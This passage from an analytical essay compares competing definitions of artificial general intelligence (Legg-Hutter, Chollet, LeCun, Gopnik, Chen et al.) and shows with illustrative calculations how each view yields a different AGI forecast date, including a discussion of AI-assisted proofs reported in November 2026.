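The exponent in the second line has more than 300,000 digits and the one in the third has 16, so a brain can perform almost none of the possible tasks.

The count is right, but any physical computer, like a person, would cover practically none of these tasks. The count therefore can't explain why a person seems so much more general than a pocket calculator. Nearly all of the tasks are also lists of answers with no pattern, which nobody would want a machine to learn.

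Hassabis's standard has the opposite problem of being too easy to meet. He described today's AI models as approximate Turing machines too. If that were enough, AGI would already exist, and he says it doesn't. His forecasts must therefore depend on how well and how quickly a system learns in practice, which is close to LeCun's point. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran similarly observes that a universal Turing machine can imitate any other machine but usually runs much more slowly, and so might be much less intelligent.

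The 747 example also shifts the comparison from one person to a whole civilisation, because nobody could design an airliner alone. Matching everything people have achieved together is a far higher standard for a machine than matching an educated adult.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Hassabis's concession about specialisation refers to the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search methods in 1997. Wolpert had already proved a version for learning, in which all methods do equally well on cases they haven't seen when their results are averaged over every possible problem, with each problem counted equally.

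To see why, suppose a task assigns "yes" or "no" to each of eight inputs, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible tasks. A learner sees the answers for seven inputs and has to guess the eighth. Any seven answers fit exactly two tasks, one with "yes" for the eighth input and one with "no". Averaged over all the tasks, every learner is therefore right half the time, whether it looks for patterns or guesses at random.

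The result depends on counting all tasks equally. Suppose instead that the answers simply alternate in an extra 10% of cases, while the other 90% of cases are spread evenly over the 256 tasks. If the first seven answers alternate, the chance that the eighth continues the pattern is:

(0.1 + 0.9/256) / (0.1 + 2 × 0.9/256) = 97%

A learner that expects patterns now does far better than a coin flip. The real world has many such regularities. Objects tend to stay where they are, neighbouring points in an image tend to look alike, and the laws of physics don't change from day to day. A learner that expects these regularities can be good at a huge variety of real tasks without contradicting the theorem.

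*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026, with LeCun as a co-author) uses the theorem to argue, reasonably, that an AI able to do anything computable isn't feasible. But it also restates the theorem as a point about resources, that a system spreading finite energy over infinitely many tasks will have almost none left for each. This is a different argument, and it assumes that every task needs its own share of energy. A child can learn the method for addition with finite effort and apply it to infinitely many sums. Only experiments on transfer can show how many real tasks are like addition.

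### The weights in Legg and Hutter's formula

Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter gave universal intelligence a mathematical definition in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its intelligence. Each μ is an environment, meaning anything a computer could simulate that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a guessing game, a chess opponent or a simulated city. The sum runs over all such environments. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, which is at most 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ, the same kind of quantity as the H in Chollet's formula. The environment's weight is 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with every extra bit.

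The formula gets around the no-free-lunch theorem by giving simple environments more weight, so an agent that expects simple patterns can score higher than one that doesn't. But the weights also decide which agents count as intelligent. Take three environments with made-up program lengths:

| Environment | Program length | Relative weight | Narrow program's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
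| Continuing a repeated pattern | 10 bits | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Playing chess | 20 bits | about 1/1,000 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Running a café | 30 bits | about 1/1,000,000 | 0 | 0.8 |

The narrow program scores higher with Legg and Hutter's weights, 0.9 to about 0.801, but the person scores higher with equal weights, averaging 0.8 to the program's 0.3. The full formula is more favorable to broad learners than this example because it includes infinitely many environments, but the ranking still depends on the weights.

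The weights in turn depend on the programming language. In a language with a one-word command for simulating a café, running a café would carry more weight than continuing a pattern. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that this makes the measure entirely subjective, because even Hutter's theoretically ideal agent can score close to the minimum with a badly chosen language.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think the same difficulty affects every attempt to put intelligence on a single scale. There are too many possible goals and environments, and any way of weighting them is arbitrary. Two equally plausible models of general intelligence might therefore give the same system very different scores. People look general partly because they are usually tested in surroundings that suit them, and a test that ignored echolocation would be unfair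 to dolphins.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that "intelligence" is a term of praise as well as a description, so a choice of tasks always reflects what someone values. Leaving out physical tasks, for example, treats mental work as more important. Some choices still suit a given purpose better than others. An economist could sensibly weight tasks by how many hours people are paid to do them, as long as nobody treats the result as a measure of intelligence in general.

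### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues would drop the word "general." They want a definition of AI's goal to be achievable, consistent and possible to assess, and they find that the popular ones fail. They consider Legg and Hutter's definition unachievable because no finite system could do well in so many environments. Assessing AI against the definition in OpenAI's charter would mean testing it on an ever-growing list of jobs. They argue that Hassabis's definition, like that of Hendrycks and colleagues, wrongly treats human abilities as general. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever, is good only by human standards, they say, because it isn't hard to write a program that beats him.

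Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) as an alternative. SAI can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't. They measure it by how fast a system learns new skills. This is close to Chollet's definition, but they don't want to use people as the standard.

Goldfeder and colleagues also predict that specialised AI will outperform general AI. Training on several tasks at once can make a model worse at each of them, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded because it was designed for that one problem. They conclude that one AI should fold proteins and another should fold laundry. Events since February 2026 have mostly favoured general models. General language models lead Playground's robotics index, ahead of models built for robots, although a specialised model was still better at pouring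 and opening doors in a simulated test. Goldfeder and colleagues allow for a broad model that specialises internally by sending different problems to different parts of its network. This makes their prediction hard to refute, because they could describe a single model that folds both proteins and laundry well as a collection of specialists.

SAI also has the problem of weights, because anyone who reports a system's learning speed has to choose which tasks to time. Goldfeder and colleagues limit the tasks outside the human range to those with utility, but deliberately leave "utility" undefined. They also set no time limit for learning. A system that needs ten years to surpass human nurses and one that needs a day can both adapt, so nobody can use the definition to estimate a date without adding a limit. With a limit, SAI would probably arrive later than AGI under most definitions, because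 it requires a system that can learn to beat people at everything they do, including physical work.

### Gopnik's trade-offs

Alison Gopnik also rejects the concept, and told Scientific American that AGI is little more than "a very good marketing slogan". Unlike LeCun, who points to all the problems people can't solve, she argues that people's abilities interfere with one another. A young child's flexible mind, for example, makes for poor long-term planning.

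If she is right, no single mind can be the best at everything, but a company could run a fast learner and a careful planner side by side, much as a family contains both children and adults.

The positive correlations between test scores are compatible with trade-offs between abilities. Rich households spend more than poor ones on both food and travel, even though every household has to divide a limited budget between them. Similarly, a developer with more computation can improve two abilities at once but still has to choose how much to devote to each. Gopnik's trade-offs would then affect what a model of a given size can do, but later models could still get better at everything.

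### The case that AGI is already here

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) take the opposite position in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*. The four researchers, from philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, argue that current language models are AGI by the standards people apply to one another. They assume that people have general intelligence, and set aside the opposing view, that nobody does, as too far from most discussion of AI. Eddy Keming Chen sums up their conclusion: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

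They start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They then remove requirements that they think don't belong in it. A general intelligence doesn't have to be perfect, master every field, work like a human brain or surpass people. Johnson, who writes for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence they consider:

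- ordinary conversation, of the kind that would pass a Turing test
- expert performance, such as gold medals in olympiads and PhD-level work in several fields
- revolutionary scientific discoveries

Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had reached the first two levels, and few people ever reach the last. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges identified GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, much more often than they identified the actual people as human. Chen and colleagues want us to judge whether machines understand something the same way we judge other people, without first looking inside their heads.

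They also answer a series of objections:

| Objection | Their answer |
|---|---|
| Models have no body | Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech |
| Models don't set their own goals | An oracle that spoke only when asked could still be intelligent |
| Models have no world model | Having one only requires predicting what would happen if things were different |
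| Models invent facts | People have false memories and state them confidently |
| Models need too much data to learn | A chess master who took ten years is as good as one who took a year |

The answer about invented facts is limited but sound, because a machine can match people without meeting a standard that no person meets. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly conclude that a machine with an unfamiliar mix of abilities will sometimes fail at things that seem obvious to people, and that such failures alone don't show that it lacks general intelligence. They add that a high IQ score doesn't show that it has general intelligence, either.

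The answer about chess masters is much weaker. It compares two players with equal skill and ignores how they acquired it, but the adaptation view defines intelligence by how skill is acquired. So the answer can persuade only people who already define intelligence by skill.

The Hawking example also has a problem. Daniel Story points out on Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues define AGI by human cognitive tasks, then dismiss requiring tasks that involve movement as a sign of bias toward humans. Will Conner, another commenter, thinks the real reason to require a body is that an intelligent system has to respond to feedback from its surroundings. AI agents that run programs and read the error messages already get some such feedback, although much less than a person gets while working in a kitchen.

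### Replies about what goes on inside

Several critics reject the rule that behaviour is enough to establish intelligence. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces this rule to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. The philosopher Tim Maudlin revives an old counterexample, a huge table that lists a good reply to every possible message. The table would pass any typed test, but no one would call it intelligent.

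Such a table couldn't exist, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 possible messages of 100 words, and the visible universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin knows this, and uses the table only to show that a system could in principle produce good output without intelligence. He then describes language models as proof that an unintelligent system doesn't need to be that large, which assumes that language models are unintelligent, the point in dispute. A model has to compress what it learned into a far smaller space than the table's, so it can't store a reply to every message. Its success on unfamiliar problems is therefore better evidence of intelligence than a table's would be.

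In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that people and models aren't comparable black boxes. He says engineers know that a language model works by predicting text, which explains its behaviour without reference to intelligence. He would accept a machine as AGI only if its known mechanism couldn't fully account for what it does. But knowing that a model predicts text doesn't explain how it arrives at a particular proof. Leon Bergen, one of the four *Nature* authors, says that researchers "do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci's standard also implies that if neuroscientists explained the brain completely, people's behaviour would no longer be evidence of intelligence. It would also be harder for a machine to qualify as AGI the better its engineers understood it.

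In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that AGI originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar conditions, and that Chen and colleagues replaced this with scores on tests that developers can prepare for. They cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while models gave confident answers.

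Some of their other evidence is now out of date. In February 2026 they wrote that models struggled with long chains of reasoning and mostly recombined known techniques in mathematics. Since then, GPT-6 Astra has completed week-long software tasks and learned games it had never seen, and the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 has solved open problems in physics. But models still perform better on tests than in ordinary work. Epoch AI found that none of six leading models met its standard for an employee.

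*Turing cycles* (2026) questions whether it makes sense to ask if AI has human-level intelligence. It argues that human-level intelligence is a "grab bag of abilities", so AI has it in one sense but not in another.

### An AGI date in the past, in the future or nowhere

People who agree with Chen and colleagues think AGI has already arrived, though they differ on when. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* made the claim for the models of 2023. It compares them to ENIAC, the 1945 computer that was slow and awkward but could be programmed for almost any calculation. On this account, the models are already general, and their quality will improve later. Defining AGI in levels can lead to the same conclusion. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed levels that classed ChatGPT as an "emerging" AGI because it was at least as good as an unskilled person at many non-physical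 tasks. For anyone who accepts this classification, AGI already exists, and a useful forecast has to be about a higher level.

Predicting a future date for AGI requires a definition that AI doesn't yet meet but could. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*. He now considers them incomplete because they don't learn from experience or make real breakthroughs. A critic could accuse him of raising the standard once models met it, but he might also have learned from the models that his old idea of AGI left out something important. Either way, his two definitions give arrival dates for AGI that are years apart.

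Critics who give no date for AGI do so for two different reasons. LeCun and Gopnik think the term doesn't describe anything coherent, so asking when AGI will arrive is like asking when a vehicle will become "general". *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) treats the term as meaningful but argues that AGI is impossible because mathematics can't adequately model the kind of system that produces human intelligence. That argument needs a further step, because a machine might match what people do without anyone having a mathematical model of how they do it. Developers built language models, for example, without a theory of how people use language.

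Surveys can easily mix these answers up. For example, ten forecasters might agree about every specific ability, including that AI became an expert in many fields in 2025 and will learn on the job as well as a person in 2031. Three count the first as AGI, four count the second, and three answer "never" because they reject the concept. The median is 2031. If two of the four then read Chen and colleagues and switch to the first definition, the median falls to 2028, although nobody has changed their forecast of any ability.

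The same forecasters could avoid this by predicting the abilities directly. Someone who rejects the concept of AGI can still estimate when an AI will keep a small company's accounts for a year without correction, or when a robot will do a new chore on request. LeCun proposes the second test himself. *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026) likewise discusses what AI still can't do, and claims like that can be proved wrong on a specific date. A useful forecast of this kind needs to specify a task, a required success rate, a cost limit and how much help people may give.

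A person who rejects general intelligence loses a reason to expect abilities to arrive together. They can still use correlations between test scores to make predictions without knowing what causes them. These correlations predict results on a new mathematics test fairly well, because it resembles many old ones, but they are a poor guide to nursing or running a café, for which few benchmarks exist. Someone without a theory of general ability should therefore give a wider range of dates for those jobs than for mathematics.

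## How each view turns the same evidence into a date

Suppose four forecasters, one for each view of intelligence, look at the same results in December 2026 and estimate when AGI will arrive. The current scores and past rates of progress they use are mostly real. The thresholds for AGI are invented because nobody knows what they are, and any other numbers labelled illustrative are invented too.

### One score and one trend

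The forecaster with the general-ability view starts from the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), 174, and the recent pace of 14 points a year. Because no ECI score stands for a typical adult, the forecaster tries two illustrative finish lines, 188 and 216:

- (188 − 174) / 14 = 1 year, or November 2027
- (216 − 174) / 14 = 3 years, or November 2029

The pace might also fall back to 6 points a year, the rate for models that didn't reason at length:

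| Finish line | At 14 points a year | At 6 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 188 | 1 year | 2.3 years |
| 216 | 3 years | 7 years |

At the present pace, raising the threshold for AGI from 188 to 216 adds two years. A slowdown adds little if the threshold is 188, but four years if it is 216. The starting point matters least. Starting from the trend line instead of from Claude Fable 5.2, which was ahead of the trend, would add only five months.

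### The slowest ability

The forecaster with the separate-skills view lists ten abilities, each scored out of 100. In an illustrative case, nine are complete, and the tenth is 50 points short and gains 5 points a year. AGI requires all ten, so it is 50 / 5 = 10 years away.

The average of the ten scores is 95%. If the forecaster assumed that average would keep rising by 12 points a year, roughly the pace between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, AGI would seem to be five months away. Doubling the speed of the slow ability cuts the actual wait to five years. More work on the other nine abilities saves no time unless some of that work also improves the slow one.

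Uncertainty makes the wait longer. Suppose three abilities are missing, and each is equally likely to take 2 years or 10. Each takes 6 years on average, but if they are independent, the chance that all three arrive within 2 years is only one in eight. The average wait for the last one is:

(1/8 × 2) + (7/8 × 10) = 9 years

If all three depend on the same breakthrough, they arrive together and the average wait is 6 years. Assuming they are independent therefore adds 3 years, and a longer list would add more.

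This method gives no date for an ability that shows no progress, such as memory storage in GPT-4 and GPT-5, because the rate is zero.

### Waiting for ideas

The forecaster with the adaptation view treats such a gap as a sign that an idea is missing. If AGI needs *k* unknown advances, and they arrive at random but at a steady average rate *λ*, then:

expected wait = k / λ

If AGI needs two more advances and one arrives every four years on average (both numbers are illustrative), the expected wait is 2 / 0.25 = 8 years. The wait falls to 4 years if AGI needs only one advance and rises to 16 if it needs four. The estimate depends mostly on *k*, the number of advances still needed, which has the least evidence behind it because past breakthroughs give a rough idea of the rate but not of how many remain.

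The spread around the average is also very wide. The chance that fewer than two advances have arrived after *t* years is e^(−λt) × (1 + λt). With the same inputs, there is a 17% chance that both arrive within three years and an 11% chance that the wait exceeds 15 years.

Under this model, a forecaster can reasonably keep predicting that AGI is the same number of years away, though people often mock such forecasts. If four years pass without an advance, the expected wait is still eight years, because the missing ideas are no closer than before. But a long period without an advance should make the forecaster doubt the assumed rate, which would push the predicted date even later.

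### Adding physical work

The forecaster with the physical-world view might accept the three-year estimate for mental work but also require a machine to do physical work. Google DeepMind's newest robot model swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52% of laboratory trials, so it failed 48% of the time. Suppose AGI requires a failure rate of 1%, and failures halve every year. Both assumptions are illustrative, and so is letting one chore stand for all physical work. The number of halvings needed is:

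log₂(48 / 1) = 5.6

Mental work is finished in late 2029 and physical work in mid-2032, so including physical work delays AGI by 2.6 years. If failures halve every six months, the robot is ready after 2.8 years, slightly before the mental work is done, so including physical work makes no difference. If the robot is allowed only one failure in a thousand, it needs 8.9 years at the original pace.

### Whether a point is always worth the same

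Dividing distance by rate assumes that a unit of progress is the same size everywhere on the scale, as a degree Celsius is. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property. Benchmark scores can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better.

The ECI's apparent solution to this problem depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes. That curve produces the equal steps behind Epoch AI's statement that "in theory" a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% is one unit of capability under this curve, and a rise from 50% to 88% is two. A straight line with a floor and a ceiling would fit the scores about as well and give steps of different sizes.

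Lewis thinks the choice of curve matters fairly little, since most reasonable curves give the same broad picture. He worries more that the tests change along with the models. Many benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit the newer models. They also separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks. The ECI corrects for such differences, but only by assuming that every benchmark has the same curve shape.

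The index's acceleration in 2024 might therefore come partly from the tests. METR's time horizons began growing faster at about the same time, but Lewis suspects a similar cause, because METR combined a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones that probably separate models more sharply. He calls this explanation far from conclusive, and the data would also fit a real acceleration.

Time horizons at least have a natural unit. But if each extra minute were an equal gain in capability, the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) and Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) would be larger than the gap between no ability at all and Opus 4.5. That seems absurd for two versions released less than three months apart. Treating each doubling as an equal gain avoids this result, but it also makes explosive growth count as steady progress. Lewis prefers to count doublings and regards the choice as partly a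 matter of taste.

Forecasts based on ECI scores can be wrong because future points may represent a different amount of real improvement than past points. Suppose each point above 174 requires twice as much real improvement as each point below it. If real improvement continued at its present pace, the index would gain 7 points a year and reach 216 in six years instead of three. Past scores can't rule this out, because no model has scored above 174 yet.

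Forecasters can still extrapolate a trend in scores without knowing what the units mean, and the best ECI score may well keep rising by 14 points a year. Lewis's objection is more damaging to the claim that 216 points means AGI. To justify that claim, forecasters would have to tie the score to an observable event, such as the first model meeting Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

Lewis recommends asking about specific consequences and considers economic measures the least bad summary, though they arrive late. He thinks AI agents have already transformed software engineering, while any effect on employment remains hard to see.

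The objection applies to the other forecasts too. A list of ten abilities needs ten scales, each with equal units. Counting missing advances doesn't require a capability scale, but it treats every advance as the same size. The objection is weaker for the robot's failure rate, since 48% means the same thing in any year, although each halving may not take equally long.

### The proofs of November 2026

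In 1859 the mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis, which sharply limits how far the number of primes can stray from a smooth estimate. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis and of its generalisation to a wider family of functions, which he had found with the company's Claude model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, after several independent checking programs had accepted the proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it is correct. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors.

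Three days after that release, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a grid with *n* rows, a computer can compute the determinant in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. The new proofs show that no method built from additions and multiplications can compute the permanent within such a limit.

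Anthropic's proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), shows that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as:

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

Here *c* is a positive constant. Any fixed power of *n* equals 2 raised to a constant times log *n*, and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows every such exponent. The bound is still far below the roughly 2^n steps that the best known method takes. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, and that the two proofs seem to use similar techniques.

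On the general-ability view, these results look like one broad ability getting stronger. Models that write software and control robots have now solved problems in number theory and the theory of computation. OpenAI had already released more than 370 mathematical results in October. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) says Quanta Magazine reported that most of them came from a single prompt. But the illustrative forecast stays the same, because the ECI combines scores on fixed tests, and proving a famous theorem doesn't raise those scores.

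The separate-skills forecast doesn't change either. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' list in 2025, so even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis can't raise the total. Proofs are also easy to check, so mathematics could advance far ahead of work that is harder to check, where even Fable 5.2 still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. This reading would be less plausible if the weak abilities soon caught up without much work aimed at improving them.

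The proofs are most relevant to the adaptation view, because developers couldn't have built in solutions that nobody had found. Some of the ideas also seem to be new. In Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz describes a construction in one of OpenAI's October proofs as "alien craziness", unlike the codes that researchers in her field had used. ARC Prize's judgement in April that paradigm-shifting innovation was well out of reach now looks much less certain.

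It is harder to judge how efficiently the systems learned. Alpöge worked with Claude for months. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Humans contributed less to another result from November, a faster method of finding the cheapest way to connect a network. According to Aaronson, its three human authors wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" and that their own work was to check and simplify them. In both cases, people had posed the problem.

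If AI can supply ideas in mathematics, it may also supply some of the ideas that AI research is missing. If that doubled the rate of advances, from one every four years to one every two, the illustrative wait for two advances would fall from eight years to four. That is a bigger change than the proofs make to any of the other forecasts. The doubling is far from certain, because a new learning method needs expensive experiments and no program can check it the way Lean checks a proof.

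People with the physical-world view have little reason to change their dates, since Moravec's paradox already led them to expect that machines would master abstract reasoning before they could do laundry. But the proofs count against the stronger claim that a mind needs a body to reason well.

Experts also disagree about how soon the field's best-known open question might be resolved. That question is whether P equals NP, or roughly whether every problem with solutions that are easy to check is also easy to solve. Fortnow points out that VP ≠ VNP supplies no technique for handling the full power of ordinary computation, and he considers P versus NP "far out of reach for man or machine". He repeats the warning in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), ten days after the new proofs. Aaronson knows the same technical obstacles but wouldn't rule out a proof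 within days or commit to a particular year.

Fortnow reasons from the ideas that are missing, while Aaronson gives more weight to the recent pace of progress. The Riemann hypothesis shows the risk of relying too heavily on missing ideas. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove it but had improved a related bound, and the company didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof. A proof came within three months anyway. This one surprise doesn't show that P versus NP will be solved as quickly, since a harder problem may need several new ideas instead of one.

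### The dates that forecasters have published

Published forecasts differ in what they date as well as when they expect it:

| Forecaster | Published | What the forecast covers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | December 2025 | "minimal AGI", able to do the mental tasks people can typically do | 50% chance by 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | AI that could replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff | median of mid-2028 |
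| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
| François Chollet, ARC Prize | August 2025 | learning any skill a human can, as efficiently | about 2030, since moved earlier |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | late 2024 | human-level AI; he rejects the term AGI | five to ten years if all goes well, possibly much longer |
| Rodney Brooks, roboticist | 2018 | AGI, as an interviewer put the question to him | 50% chance by 2200 |

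All of these forecasts predate the November proofs, and the oldest reflect the forecaster's view more than current evidence. Brooks's more recent predictions are about robots. On January 1, 2026, he predicted that robots' hands would still be far less dexterous than people's after 2036.

Legg and Hassabis work at the same company and give similar years for AGI, but they disagree about how much AI will be able to do by then. Legg's minimal AGI only has to do what people can typically do, and he expects some years to pass before "full AGI" matches exceptional people. Hassabis's test of rediscovering general relativity is much harder, yet he expects AGI at about the time Legg gives even odds for minimal AGI. Part of this disagreement may come from the ten months between the two forecasts.

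LeCun's date is earlier than his criticism of language models might suggest. He thinks AI needs a different architecture, but he has spent years working on one, and in 2024 he described his estimate as not very different from Hassabis's. Brooks shares LeCun's emphasis on the physical world but named a year more than 160 years later, so the two disagree more about how soon someone will build an intelligent machine than about what intelligence requires.

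Chollet has moved his date earlier twice without changing his definition. In 2025 he cut his estimate from about ten years to about five, partly because models had begun to adapt to unfamiliar puzzles. He moved the date earlier again because of GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC games. The adaptation forecast gives an earlier date if fewer advances are missing or if they arrive faster, and he could have revised either assumption.

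The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has moved its forecast later and then earlier. Its scenario *AI 2027*, from April 2025, had AI automating coding in 2027. By the end of 2025 Kokotajlo's median was late 2029, and four months later it was mid-2028. The group relies heavily on METR's time horizons, and Lewis notes that it extends the horizon for 80% success to between about 3 and 125 years of human work.

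That is a 40-fold range for the required horizon, but only 5.4 doublings. If the 80% horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the rate one estimate gives for the 50% horizon, crossing the whole range would take 19 months. If each doubling took a year, it would take more than five years. So while horizons grow this fast, even large uncertainty about the required horizon changes the date only modestly. Most of the risk to the forecast is that horizons stop growing this fast.

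In 2011, Legg forecast human-level AI with a mean date of 2028, based largely on the growth of computing power. He made that forecast before language models, reasoning models or any of the ARC tests existed, and he has stayed close to 2028 since.
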